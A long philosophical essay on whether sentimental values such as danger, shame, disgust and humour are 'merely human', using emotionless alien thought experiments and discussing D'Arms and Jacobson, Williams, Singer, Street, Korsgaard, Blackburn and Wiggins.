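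The alien will give up as much as 10 units to avoid the risk on the cliff path and 9 to avoid the risk on the forest path. A human warden might put a "Danger" sign on the cliff path but leave the forest path without one, along with a canal towpath where the chance of harm is 0.1% and the expected loss is 1 unit. This groups the forest with the canal, although their expected losses differ by 8 units, and separates it from the cliff, although those losses differ by only 1. The alien adjusts its behaviour smoothly to the figures, so it can't see why anyone would sort the paths this way, and a sharp cutoff seems to it like a superstition.

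Real wardens are vaguer than that, and D'Arms agrees that questions about how much risk is enough have no sharp answers. But a vague threshold would puzzle the alien just as much, since it would want to know why the threshold is near 10 units rather than 200.

Parents argue about whether it is dangerous for children to head the ball in soccer. D'Arms points out that they may agree on how likely a concussion is and how bad it would be, and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous. He thinks they are disagreeing about whether heading merits fear, including the way fear holds attention and changes priorities. The alien could give the parents every figure they asked for, but it would have nothing to add about whether heading merits fear.

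Still, the alien isn't reckless. It will stay off the cliff path if it values the view at less than 10 units, and it will get out of the way of a bear. Even without fear, it has most of the reasons to avoid dangerous things, because being hurt is bad for its goals too. It lacks only a reason to treat everything above a certain line as a class. In this respect danger is a poor model for comedy, because it is hard to see what reason to care about jokes would be left without amusement.

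### An alarm without fear

Even that may concede too much to D'Arms, because emotionless agents sometimes need to draw lines. Suppose that a railing costs 9.5 units and would remove all the risk from either path. The alien will buy one for the cliff path but not for the forest path. Where it draws this line, however, depends on the price of railings. If they cost 5 units each, it will buy two, and if they cost 12, it will buy none. It can make all these choices without thinking that one of the paths is dangerous.

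An agent with limited attention is a harder case for D'Arms, whose alien seems to have time to weigh every risk it meets. Such an agent might face thousands of risks, with only a rough, quick estimate of the expected loss from each. Studying a risk properly takes time and effort equivalent to 4.75 units and lets the agent halve the expected loss. Studying the cliff path saves 5 units, a net gain of 0.25, while studying the forest path saves 4.5 units, a net loss of 0.25. The agent should therefore install an alarm that goes off when the rough estimate exceeds 9.5 units, which gives it a use for a line between the two paths even though it has never been afraid.

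D'Arms suggests that without a sense of fear we would have no interest in sorting things by whether they are dangerous. This looks too strong as a claim about every possible agent, because limited attention would be enough to give an agent an interest in some sorting of this kind.

But "sets off my alarm" may not mean what "dangerous" means. Benjamin Stanford imagines a camper who faints when he is afraid. If a bear charged his tent, fear would leave him helpless, but it would still be fitting, because the bear is dangerous whether or not he faints. If the agent's alarm jams its controls whenever a bear approaches, the agent should switch off the alarm for bears. Bears would then stop being alarming, if "alarming" simply means "worth an alarm".

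The agent could improve its concept by counting a thing as alarming if an alarm would be worthwhile for a properly working agent of its type. The bear would then count even while the controls are jammed. This concept is much closer to "dangerous", because it allows a difference between what is alarming and what is worth being alarmed by for the agent at the time. But the threshold would still depend on how much attention it takes to study a risk. If a faster processor cut that to 2 units, the threshold would fall from 9.5 to 4, and the forest path would become alarming. It would be odd to say that a forest path became dangerous because hikers got quicker at reading maps.

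We could also make the alarm more like fear, so that it interrupts whatever the agent is doing and makes it flee or freeze. But D'Arms and Jacobson identify fear by this goal and this sort of urgent behaviour, so they might have to say that the agent is afraid, and it would no longer be a clear example of an agent without emotions. The alarm therefore leaves much of D'Arms's argument intact. An agent without emotions can have a use for a threshold, but the threshold comes from its own limitations, and the more closely the agent's concept resembles ours, the harder it is to be sure that the agent has nothing like fear.

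### Deep and wide concerns

None of this shows that anything merits fear or shame. The alien might agree that "dangerous" means "meriting fear" and add that, as far as it can tell, nothing does. D'Arms and Jacobson answer by appealing to the human concern behind the emotion. In a passage on anger that Olson quotes, they say that a concern is *deep* if getting rid of it would be impossible or require great sacrifice. It is *wide* if it shows up in various commitments and psychological tendencies that support one another. They claim that depth and width together "can vindicate sentimental values as the source of anthropocentric reasons."

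The concern behind anger is with what people do and why they do it. Suppose a pill removed anger and left everything else alone. People who took it would presumably still distinguish a kick from a stumble, want apologies for the kick, and remember who had kicked them when they next chose a business partner. This is roughly what D'Arms and Jacobson mean when they say that the rest of our moral psychology ratifies the concern. Other concerns are either hard to remove or connected to much else that a person cares about, but not both. A lifelong dread of spiders may be very hard to remove, but little else that a person cares about depends on it. A keen chess player may have built his friendships and holidays around the game, but he could still replace it with another.

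For shame, the argument seems to go like this:

1. Human beings everywhere are prone to shame, and could lose it only at an enormous cost, if at all.
2. Since they are going to feel it anyway, they need standards for when to feel it.
3. The concern behind shame runs through much else that they care about, and reflection doesn't undermine it.
4. So some things really do merit shame, and human beings have reasons to be ashamed of them.
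5. These are also reasons to act as shame dictates, by concealing the shameful thing.

The second step comes from "Demystifying Sensibilities". In a passage Walker quotes, D'Arms and Jacobson write that the role of these values in human life makes scepticism about them "moot", because "human nature forces us to take them seriously." The fifth step is in the abstract of *Rational Sentimentalism*. Most of the argument's problems are in the move from the third step to the fourth.

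In the same abstract, D'Arms and Jacobson describe sentimental values as giving practical reasons to humans, "though not to all rational agents". On a web page from around 2014, D'Arms says that emotions reveal reasons that a different sort of rational creature need not share. They don't think that the alien is irrational, or that a better argument would persuade it. An alien that had evolved something like shame might have similar reasons, but they would come from its own psychology.

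It is less clear what D'Arms and Jacobson should say about a human who is like the alien. According to the abstract, a shameful trait gives people reasons that don't depend on whether they are disposed to be ashamed of it. That is sensible in the case of a swindler who has talked himself out of shame. But the first step of the argument would be false of someone born with no capacity for shame. Either she has the reasons because other humans feel shame, in which case it would be good to know why belonging to a species matters so much, or she is in the alien's position. If Yao reads D'Arms and Jacobson correctly, they would say she doesn't have the reasons. They could soften this result by pointing out how broad the concern is, since she might still care about her standing among other people in many other ways.

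### Xenophobia and revenge

Olson's first worry is that xenophobia might also pass the test. Fear of outsiders and hostility towards them seem to be widespread human tendencies and very hard to root out, so if every deep and wide concern made its emotion fitting, xenophobia would be fitting too. Olson calls the view that would follow "anthropozealotry" and thinks it unacceptable.

D'Arms and Jacobson deny that everything that matters to all human beings is a source of reasons, because critical reflection undermines some human tendencies. In the case of xenophobia, they can also point out that their list of natural emotions includes fear but not fear of strangers. Fear fits what is dangerous, and most strangers aren't dangerous. A deep and wide concern with our own safety supports the claim that some things merit fear, but it doesn't follow that everything people commonly fear merits it.

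Olson then asks why reflection couldn't undermine revenge as well. D'Arms and Jacobson think that anger aims at retaliation and that their theory counts against utilitarian theories of punishment. But a utilitarian has reflected, and has concluded that making an offender suffer is bad unless it does somebody some good. D'Arms and Jacobson can't dismiss that conclusion just because retaliation comes naturally, since they have admitted that some natural tendencies don't survive reflection.

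D'Arms and Jacobson might say that the utilitarian is committing the moralistic fallacy. In the interview, D'Arms says that it may be better to turn the other cheek, but that this doesn't show that nobody has wronged you. But if moral objections never bear on whether anger fits, then moral objections to xenophobia don't bear on whether hostility towards outsiders fits either. They would have to show that the xenophobe has the facts wrong, which is easy when he thinks the new neighbours are poisoning the well, but harder when he knows all about them and just doesn't want them there. They could say that his hostility clashes with other things he cares about, but so does many people's desire for revenge.

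Olson's second worry, which goes further, is that the supposed reasons may not be real. He agrees that humans probably couldn't get rid of anger and the desire to retaliate. But he says that human psychology may be "largely alienated from normative and evaluative reality," even if that sounds tragic.

D'Arms replies that scepticism of this sort is no special problem for sentimental values. One can doubt in a seminar room whether anything is truly shameful, but one can equally doubt whether anything is morally or rationally obligatory. He also doubts that any sceptic could stop using the concepts of these values, because we need them to manage emotions we will have anyway.

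The first point works against a rationalist who is confident about duty and doubts only shame, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts both. The second shows that we can't live as sceptics, not that the sceptic is wrong. A straight stick standing in water still looks bent to us however much optics we learn. D'Arms and Jacobson would reply that the stick has a shape that doesn't depend on how we see it, so our eyes can get it wrong, whereas nothing is shameful apart from what merits shame. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks we have misperceived what is shameful, but Olson can put his doubt in terms of merit and ask whether anything merits shame at all.

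### Caring because we can't help it

Yao objects to the same step on different grounds. She quotes D'Arms and Jacobson as saying that when only extraordinary measures, such as totalitarian indoctrination, could eliminate a concern, this "supports the claim that it provides genuine reasons for action." She thinks they can't legitimately infer what we have reason to care about from what we naturally care about. Someone who sincerely wonders whether she is justified in caring about something will almost never find it helpful to hear that she can't stop. For example, if a woman wonders whether she should still be angry with her dead father, telling her how hard it would be to get over her anger doesn't answer her question.

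Yao also offers a kinder reading. On this reading, a moral theory for human beings to live by must be one they could adopt without severe repression, so facts about what they can't change are relevant to it. She calls this a perfectly good constraint, but she thinks applying it requires evidence from history and actual cultures, not only from psychology and neuroscience. One would have to look at societies that enforced a norm against some natural emotion and see whether enough people managed to make the norm their own.

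On the more charitable reading, D'Arms and Jacobson have a defensible claim, though a weaker one than they wanted. If people can't stop feeling shame, a moral code that forbids it altogether is a bad code for people. But shame could still be a misfortune that is never a fitting response to anything. They need a further argument to show that some things merit shame.

D'Arms and Jacobson may think they have one. Yao quotes their admission that it is "notoriously difficult to defend fundamental evaluative claims in the abstract", and that their defence of depth and width relies partly on how plausible it is in particular cases. They ask readers to consider what they would have to give up if nothing were ever shameful, or if no betrayal ever merited anger. Most people who consider the cases will probably find that they believe in merited anger more firmly than in any theory that rules it out.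 This is a respectable way to argue in ethics, and Yao sees nothing suspicious in it. She objects that D'Arms and Jacobson present it as a vindication from natural facts, when it defends some evaluative commitments by appeal to others.

Yao also objects that the list of thirteen natural emotions leaves out gratitude, love, hope and nostalgia, as well as emotions that perhaps only people from certain religious or ethical traditions feel. She asks why the needs of a science should decide which feelings count, since nobody who wonders whether her hope is justified cares whether hope is a natural emotion. Berker, in his commentary on the book, likewise asks why D'Arms and Jacobson restrict their theory to the sentimental values.

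D'Arms and Jacobson defend the restriction on the grounds that all human beings have a stake in what merits shame, while people could live without an emotion confined to one culture. But this makes the boundary at humanity harder to defend against two objections. A rationalist thinks that reasons should apply beyond the species. Someone impressed by Yao's examples may think that if a shared emotional nature can give reasons to humans but not to aliens, a shared upbringing could give reasons to Confucians but not to everyone else. D'Arms and Jacobson can reply that upbringing doesn't make a concern deep enough. They would then be relying on depth alone, since an emotion specific to one culture may be as wide as any other.

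### Defining danger without fear

Berker also challenges the claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement fits without mentioning those responses. D'Arms and Jacobson themselves describe what would follow if he were right. In a 2003 passage quoted by Benjamin Stanford, they write that if danger could be understood independently of fear, a sentimentalist account of the fearsome would be "not circular but superfluous." We could find out what is fearsome by looking for danger, without needing to consult our sense of fear.

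The philosopher François Schroeter has proposed such a definition, according to which something is dangerous if it is liable to cause harm. D'Arms can reply with the cherry example. If "liable" covers any chance of harm, cherries are dangerous, and if it means "likely enough", we still need to know how likely the harm must be.

This reply is weaker than it looks. "Heavy" also names one end of a continuum, and nobody thinks we need a special emotion to understand it. A suitcase is heavy if it weighs a lot for a suitcase, or more than its owner can comfortably carry. Perhaps an activity is dangerous if it is risky compared with similar activities, or riskier than its benefits justify. D'Arms's best evidence against this is the argument about soccer. Parents who agree about the risks can still seriously disagree about whether soccer is dangerous, whereas people who agree about a suitcase's weight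 soon lose interest in whether to call it heavy. But the parents may simply be disagreeing about how much risk a game is worth, and the alien could take part in that disagreement.

Pride and amusement are harder to define in this way. A definition of pride as fitting what is both good and one's own would have to specify how close the connection must be, since people take pride in a cousin's medal or a local team's victory. Amusement is hard to define by incongruity, the usual suggestion, because a wrong date on a gravestone is incongruous but usually isn't funny. D'Arms and Jacobson reject the suggestion, and nobody has an obviously better one.

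Stanford focuses on disgust. He argues that people's beliefs strongly influence what disgusts them, and that D'Arms and Jacobson can't allow this if they want disgust to be indispensable. If we can define the disgusting as the contaminating, and explain contamination without mentioning disgust, then disgust is dispensable. Much depends on what "contaminating" means. Soup in a brand-new bedpan carries no more germs than soup in a bowl, yet many people would refuse it. If the soup is disgusting, contamination must involve more than germs, and we may need disgust to explain what else it involves. If the soup isn't disgusting, many people are mistaken to be disgusted by it, which D'Arms and Jacobson can accept as easily as anyone.

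So Berker's challenge seems most promising for fear and least promising for amusement. Even a successful definition of the amusing would do little to settle whose reasons these are, since the alien could apply it to every joke and still have no use for the results. But a definition of danger would mention harm, and the alien already cares about harm to itself, so a successful definition would make it seem that danger was never an anthropocentric value.

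### Can the reasons be fundamental?

In *The alchemists*, Na'aman (2024) doubts that the two halves of D'Arms and Jacobson's theory fit together. The theory grounds certain values and reasons in facts about human sentiments, so the sentiments explain why the values exist. But according to *The alchemists*, it also treats the same facts about values and reasons as fundamental, and a fundamental fact is normally one that nothing else explains. Na'aman calls this a promise of alchemy, doubts that D'Arms and Jacobson can keep it, and suggests another interpretation of what they might be doing.

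D'Arms and Jacobson could try to answer by explaining separately why humans have standards of shame at all and why a particular act is shameful. Humans have these standards because they are prone to shame and can't get rid of it. But suppose a man denies knowing an old friend to impress a new one. His act is shameful because of what he did to his friend, and D'Arms and Jacobson could say that we needn't appeal to a moral law or to the total amount of happiness to explain why it merits shame. The value would then be fundamental in the sense that no deeper value explains it, even though psychology explains why humans have the standard.

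This removes the contradiction, but only by using "fundamental" in a modest sense. Olson can still ask whether anybody ought to accept the standard, and D'Arms and Jacobson can answer only by pointing back to the depth and width of the concern. They would avoid that question if they called the reasons fundamental in the stronger sense, with nothing to explain them. But they would then have given up the idea that our emotions explain why we have a reason to be ashamed, so they could no longer say that the alien has no such reason because it lacks those emotions.

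## The case that every value belongs to some kind of valuer

D'Arms and Jacobson concede that the alien has no reason of its own to care what merits shame. This sounds damaging because it suggests that shame has less authority than values that even an alien would have to respect, but some philosophers think there are no such values. On their view, the dinner guest's reasons to guard its minerals and humans' reasons to keep a comic novel in print both depend on what the agent cares about, and reason alone would supply neither. If they are right, calling the funny "merely human" identifies whose value it is without showing that anything is wrong with it.

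### Hume's regret

David Hume reluctantly reached part of this conclusion early in his career. In 1740, while preparing the third volume of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, which deals with morals, he asked for advice from Francis Hutcheson, professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, who also traced moral judgement to feeling. In a letter of March 16, Hume told Hutcheson that he wished from his heart he could avoid concluding that morality, if sentiment alone determines it, "regards only human Nature & human Life."

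Hume argued that reason is the same in all rational beings, so a morality that came from reason would hold for all of them. But only experience could tell us whether other beings share our sentiments, and we have no experience of beings superior to us. He thought such beings might have given us moral feelings to guide our lives, as they gave us bodily sensations, without having either themselves.

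Hume returned to the subject in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779. In Part III Demea, the most orthodox of the three speakers, says that gratitude, resentment, pity, envy and other sentiments "have a plain reference to the state and situation of man". He argues that they help a vulnerable, sociable animal stay alive and active, so it is unreasonable to ascribe them to a supreme being. Demea wants to protect God's mystery, not to cast doubt on morality, and he doesn't simply speak for Hume. Cleanthes replies in Part IV that a wholly simple and unchanging mind would have no thought, will or feeling, and so would be no mind at all.

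Even if superior beings feel no pity, they may still have reason to avoid cruelty. Hume's conclusion depends on the assumption that a morality of sentiment applies only to those who share the sentiment. Many of his critics make the same assumption, and some of his defenders reject it.

### A test that doesn't exist

Hume's regret suggests that morality would be better off if higher beings recognised it too. In his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams traces this sort of wish to the old belief that human beings have a definite measure of importance in the universe. Renaissance admirers of human dignity thought the measure was high. Luther thought humans were wretchedly fallen, but that their fall was of the greatest concern to God. According to Williams, a modern writer who concludes from the size of the galaxy that human life is insignificant still holds the belief and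 has only put the measure close to zero, though he may think he has given the belief up.

Williams thinks there is no test of cosmic importance. If the universe has no point of view, human activities can't pass or fail such a test, so it is a mistake to feel small because they seem to fail it. They can matter or not matter only from our own point of view, at least until we meet other creatures whose opinion we could respect. This is an argument against Sidgwick's appeal to the point of view of the universe.

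Williams claims only that human beings are more important to us, which is hardly surprising. He is easily misread as ranking humans above other animals, and Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, says that people have misunderstood his essay.

Critics reply that racists could say the same about their own race. Williams answers that when racists had to justify themselves to outsiders, "he's black" was plainly not enough, so they made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people accept "it's a human being" as a reason by itself. People who hear that someone is trapped in a burning building send for the fire brigade without asking whether the person can use language or remember the past. It is also unclear how such abilities would help to justify eating animals or spraying insects. Williams calls the variety of insects one of the most spectacular things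 evolution has produced, but that variety gives us no reason to stop using insecticide.

Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove that the attitude isn't a prejudice, since a critic could say that it runs too deep for us even to invent excuses for it. But the critic still has to offer a better standard. Singer judges how serious a killing is by whether the individual killed has properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those properties should count when being human doesn't. We admire them, but we also care about human beings as such. If the answer is that the world is simply better for containing self-aware creatures, that brings back the idea of cosmic importance.

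Singer's answer is that suffering is what ultimately matters, and that self-aware beings can suffer in special ways. Williams objects to the model many utilitarians use, an impartial observer who takes on all suffering equally. He says that anyone who did this for a few seconds would find it an unendurable nightmare and would want to annihilate the planet. This doesn't seem a strong objection, because a doctor treating a hundred casualties can believe that each one's pain counts equally without feeling all of it. Williams is more persuasive when he says that concern for animals, though not a concern for humans, is itself a human disposition, which we extend by reflecting on it rather than by leaving human life behind. He quotes a dictionary that defines "humane" partly by tenderness towards "the lower animals".

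### The benevolent aliens

Williams ends with several stories about aliens, one of them about disgust. The visitors are kind and intelligent, but their faces seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live with us at close quarters. A philosopher might say that their kindness matters morally and their looks don't. Williams then supposes that they gently set about making the whole world what we would call more disgusting. If disgust has no authority because the aliens don't share it, it is hard to say what we would be losing. A utilitarian could count our discomfort, but then a pill that removed it would be as good as a cleaner world, and most people would probably feel that it wasn't.

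In another story, the aliens are pleasant to look at and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that cultural independence and loyalty to one's own species lead to instability and injustice, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Humans divide into collaborators, who accept moral principles they share with the aliens, and resisters, who organise to defend humanity.

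In Williams's harsher version of the story, the aliens, still fair-minded and well informed, then conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that things will never get better in this part of the universe until we are gone. Williams doesn't claim that the collaborators would have to agree. But if they hesitated, their reluctance might, by their own standards, be one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

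Singer replied that people have heard this question before, in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, usually from someone who wants to make doubters feel like traitors. The question puts the division between us and them ahead of what is right, and Singer would rather be on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that fair judges could ever find our removal necessary to prevent much greater injustice and misery. But if it were necessary, he says, we should reject the instinct to side with our species, as we should reject the instinct to side with our tribe.

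Singer is right that the question can't settle anything by itself, since a segregationist could ask it too. Williams partly agrees. He says people can argue about the merits of group loyalty, and that lies and violence often go with it. But Singer also assumes that what is right doesn't depend on any side's way of valuing things. Williams denies this, and repeating the comparison with tribalism doesn't show he is wrong.

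This disagreement matters less for jokes and disgust than one might expect. Williams and Singer disagree about whether to favour human beings, which is a question about whom or what we should care about. The hiker who wants people to leave the canyon alone isn't favouring anybody. Someone could agree with Singer in rejecting loyalty to the species and still think that awe at the canyon is fitting, provided she stops requiring its value to be independent of every valuer.

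### Reasons from the inside

Williams says little in the essay about what makes something a reason if there is no cosmic point of view. Street, whose evolutionary argument led her to conclude that value depends on the attitudes of valuers, offers a theory she calls Humean constructivism. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a critical seminar handout, defines it as the view that something is a reason for an agent to act if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all her other judgements about what is valuable and what she has reason to do.

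Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and that flying is the only way to do it. Street thinks she can't also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason to get on a plane. If she sincerely said she had no reason to, we would doubt that she really thought she had to get to Rome. This standard is part of what it is to take oneself to have a reason, and no outside authority imposes it. It applies even if she hasn't discovered that flying is the only way, so she can be wrong about her own reasons although they all come from her.

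An agent's judgements may also conflict. The handout's example is Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chilli and to live a long and healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts. For Street, the deeper judgement takes priority. A judgement is deeper the more strongly Beth holds it and the closer it is to the centre of her web of judgements. This resembles the depth and width of D'Arms and Jacobson's theory, but it concerns what one person values rather than what human nature makes hard to give up.

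Street's theory treats the dinner guest and the other diners alike. If the guest values its minerals and nothing it values commits it to caring about comedy, it has reason to protect the minerals but none to stay for the jokes. The other diners do have reason to stay, and both they and the guest can be perfectly coherent.

Other constructivists think coherence demands much more. Walden describes a dispute in which Kantians look to "practical reason as such", the general capacity for deliberation that all agents share, while Humeans like Street also look to what makes agents different. On the Kantian view, every agent who deliberates is committed to some moral conclusions. Street's view allows for the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor who values torturing people for fun, has all his facts straight and never contradicts himself. Street accepts that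 such a person would have reason to torture.

The handout disputes Street's claim that she derives all this from an analysis of valuing, without assuming anything about what people ought to do. Suppose I judge that *you* have conclusive reason to get to Rome. My judgement implies that you have a reason to board the plane. But my judgement may be wrong, and you may have no reason to go to Rome at all. So when the woman judges her own case, the step from "her judgement implies that she has a reason" to "she has a reason" needs support too. Street identifies an agent, in an important sense, with the agent's strongest and most central values. That may be plausible, but it is a substantive claim about whose judgements give the agent reasons.

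Another question in the handout is what makes the theory itself true. If it is a normative fact that reasons depend on attitudes, then on Street's view that fact must also depend on attitudes. The fact that it does must in turn depend on attitudes, and so on without end. She could avoid this regress by treating her theory as a description of what reasons are, rather than a claim about what anyone should do. Such a description could hold everywhere even if no value did.

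### Indifferent on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational, and the example seems to show that some preferences are mistaken even if they are coherent. Street answered him in the paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, summarizes her argument.

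In one version of the story, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he does all he can to cancel it. Street points out that the man is in conflict with himself, so we may object to how he treats his later self, whatever we think of the preference.

Her own eccentric, Indy, goes through a regular psychological change because of some strange evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, rather like a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. His attitude to this pain is the same all week. He expects it calmly on Monday, stays calm on Tuesday and doesn't regret it on Wednesday. With these details filled in, he no longer looks obviously irrational.

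The blog post's objection is that Indy isn't responding to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding his pain and infer that it was Tuesday. Suppose he has to choose between two sessions on a machine. On Tuesday it would give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday so that his usual detachment didn't help, and on Wednesday it would give him moderate suffering. If he chooses Wednesday, he minds suffering much as we do and was never really indifferent to it. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

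This shows that Indy is less alien than he first appears. It doesn't prove that someone who chose the Tuesday session would be getting an independent fact wrong. Street could accept that such a person is coherent and has reason to choose as he does, and say that he seems mad to us because he is hard to imagine. But Indy seemed reasonable because he didn't suffer on Tuesdays, so she couldn't make a man who would suffer seem reasonable in the same way.

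If agony gives a reason to every agent who understands it, then not every value is parochial in the way that humor is. Everyone accepts that the dinner guest could be coherent, but to show that every value is parochial, Street also has to defend the coherence of people who are indifferent to pain, and even of Caligula.

The word "human" is also misleading on Street's theory, because reasons belong to individuals. A man who coherently doesn't care for comedy has no more reason to listen to jokes than the dinner guest has. A swindler who has talked himself out of shame, and has no remaining value that would condemn him, has no reason to be ashamed, though D'Arms and Jacobson would say he does. Street therefore defends the funny and the shameful against the objection that they don't bind aliens, but her theory implies that they may not bind some humans either.

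### Important to whom?

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, agrees that all value belongs to some valuer, but thinks one individual's reasons can also be reasons for others. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argues that whatever is good is good *for* someone, and that nothing can be important without being important to some person or animal. When people claim that human beings are more important than other animals, she asks to whom. A pig's life may mean everything to the pig even if it matters little to the farmer. On her view, we can't step outside both points of view to find out which of them matters more.

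So far she sounds like Williams. But she thinks that each of us, in pursuing what is good for us, makes a claim on everyone else:

1. When I decide to pursue something because it is good for me, I treat it as worth pursuing, and I expect other people to respect that.
2. I am therefore treating my good as good absolutely, which for Korsgaard means good from everyone's point of view.
3. Much of what I claim this standing for, such as food and freedom from pain, is good for me as an animal, and not only as a rational being.
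4. If my good deserves that standing because I am a creature for whom things can be good or bad, then the good of every other such creature deserves it too.

Korsgaard's argument gives the dinner guest a reason to spare the comic novel if the guest demands respect for its own ends. The book is good for the people who laugh at it, and the guest has to take their good into account even though it doesn't find the book funny. But this reason depends on those readers and not on an inherent interest in comedy, so the guest could burn the book without wronging anyone once the last reader had died.

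Street would resist the second step. A chess player wants to win and treats winning as worth some effort, but he doesn't think his opponent has a reason to let him win. Perhaps the guest sees its minerals the same way, and would fight off thieves without thinking that they wrong it.

In an earlier work, Korsgaard gives an answer that applies to people. She asks readers to imagine someone mistreating them, and says they would resent it as well as dislike it, and think the other person had an obligation to stop. Many people would recognise this reaction in themselves. But the philosopher Simon Blackburn points out that the crucial step looks just like Adam Smith's appeal to the victim's resentment. If the argument depends on resentment, it may not work on a guest who has never resented anything. Korsgaard would reply that it depends on what the guest must think in order to act for reasons at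 all, but the example of the chess player makes it doubtful that the guest must think any such thing.

### Obligations without the feeling

Samuel Kerstein, writing on the Kantian side of a published debate with Blackburn, thinks that sentimentalists can't explain the most familiar feature of moral obligations, that people have them whatever they feel. As he understands Blackburn, a person's obligation rests on the displeasure she feels when she imagines breaking it and considers the matter from a common point of view, so someone who feels no displeasure has no obligation. Kerstein imagines a man with no sympathy for a minority in his society, and says that on Blackburn's account the man has no obligation not to abuse its members. Since a categorical imperative binds everyone within its scope, and many people lack the required feelings, sentimentalism seems to leave no categorical imperatives.

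Blackburn answers in "Must We Weep for Sentimentalism?" (2006) that he is explaining moral judgement, not setting conditions for having obligations. Parents have a duty to look after their young children because the children have needs and no one else will meet them. The duty remains if the parents stop caring, just as a debt remains if the debtor stops thinking about it. Feelings explain why we judge that parents have this duty. Blackburn agrees that without these feelings we wouldn't have condemned neglectful parents and might have been neglectful ourselves, and that parents who lack them are likely to neglect their children. But he calls it "false and deadly" to add that such parents have no duty.

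Blackburn tests the answer on imaginary societies. If people somewhere neglect their children and admire one another for it, he condemns them more severely, because the children are just as miserable and the adults are also proud of it. Manners, however, do depend on local attitudes. In some society it might be insulting to give a present in return for a present, and there it would be wrong to do what we consider polite. He judges cruelty by what it does to its victims, even when it comes from "the wicked Martian heart". If Martians approve of causing pain for fun, he doesn't conclude that it is all right on Mars.

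One of Hume's own examples helps the rationalists. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, and thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity but, strictly speaking, no justice. Blackburn uses Smith to improve on this. We can imagine the creatures' resentment when we take something they cherish, and if we can't dismiss it, we are already aware of treating them unjustly. So a morality of sentiment can protect beings outside our species. But if we were the weak creatures and the unfeeling visitor were the strong one, we could judge that it was treating us unjustly, while it would have no resentment of its own to help it see why.

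Kerstein could reply that he wants an obligation the visitor would be irrational to ignore, and Blackburn offers only our judgement that the visitor has an obligation. Blackburn doubts that anyone can do better. He says Kerstein admits that Kantians have not yet shown that villains are in anything like self-contradiction, and he compares looking for such a proof to looking for the Holy Grail. This is a reasonable defence of sentimentalism about morality, since the rival theory hasn't delivered what it promised. But it doesn't show that Street is wrong about Caligula, because Blackburn can say that the emperor ought to stop while agreeing that no argument need move him.

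### Accepting the label

Blackburn's answer works less well for jokes than for the neglect of children. He says that moral confidence would falter if it were morally all right to have the opposite feelings. If it were fine to approve of neglecting children, it would be hard to believe that neglecting them was wrong. But it is all right for the dinner guest not to be amused. Blackburn discusses a chemical, phenol-thio-urea, that tastes bitter to some people and bland to others. He says that neither group is wrong, and that if one of them grew into a huge majority, we might say that the chemical had become bitter, or bland. Comic value seems more like this bitterness than like the wrongness of cruelty. One can still say that a joke is funny because of its timing and its last line, and not because anyone laughs, but a visitor that isn't amused is not at fault.

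Shamefulness may be more like cruelty. The man who denies knowing his old friend has treated the friend badly, and we don't think beings who saw nothing wrong in that would merely have different taste. Disgust is harder to classify, and Williams's example of the worm-faced aliens doesn't settle the question, because we can be horrified by the world they want without thinking they are wrong to want it.

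Whether the position answers the charge of being merely human therefore depends on what the charge is. If it is that the funny gives no reason to a being with no sense of humour, Street accepts it, and so could Williams. They deny that this is a defect, because they don't think any other value does better. But someone who still believes that a genuine value must give reasons to every rational agent can take the failure of all values to do so as proof that there are no genuine values. Comparing jokes with minerals, or with morality, can't decide between these conclusions, because the choice depends on whether it is sensible to demand universal reasons. For comedy that demand never had much support, and people who give it up lose very little. It is much harder to give up for torture, because Street has to accept that Caligula had a reason to torture people and made no mistake.

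## The case that an agent without emotions misses something real

Someone born without colour vision can learn that ripe tomatoes are red but will never see their colour. We don't conclude from this that tomatoes have no colour. Some philosophers think the dinner guest is in much the same position with jokes. On their view, the joke really is funny, and the guest's indifference is a limitation of the guest. Street's theory implies instead that the guest overlooks nothing, since it has its own goals and reasons and the other diners have theirs.

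Philosophers who think an agent without emotions misses something real disagree about what it misses. David Wiggins and John McDowell think that values are real, but that we can't explain what they are without mentioning the feelings of creatures who appreciate them. Mark Johnston and Christine Tappolet think emotions make us aware of values that exist regardless of what anyone feels, much as eyes make us aware of shapes.

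### The red postbox

Wiggins compared value with colour in his 1976 British Academy lecture, *Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life*. A British postbox stays red when the street is empty, and its redness isn't a relation to a particular person, as being somebody's father is. Yet Wiggins calls colour an anthropocentric category, because only creatures with senses something like ours could take an interest in it. An alien physicist could measure all the light that the street reflects and never need the word "red". Two surfaces can look the same red in daylight while reflecting different mixtures of wavelengths, so the physicist might not group them together from the readings.

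A postbox may therefore really belong to a category that humans have only because of what humans are like. The rationalist argues against comedy from the guest's lack of interest in jokes. But if that lack of interest showed that nothing is funny, the physicist's lack of interest in red would show that postboxes have no colour.

Wiggins's lecture was about whether life has meaning. The philosopher Richard Taylor had suggested that Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever, would have a meaningful life if the gods also gave him a craving to roll stones. Wiggins objected that people don't see their own lives this way. They usually want something because they think it is worth wanting, and might lose heart if they came to believe that its only merit was that they wanted it. Likewise, someone who laughs at a joke thinks she is laughing at something about the joke. Wiggins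 is surely right about how valuing seems to the person doing it, but that impression could be an illusion.

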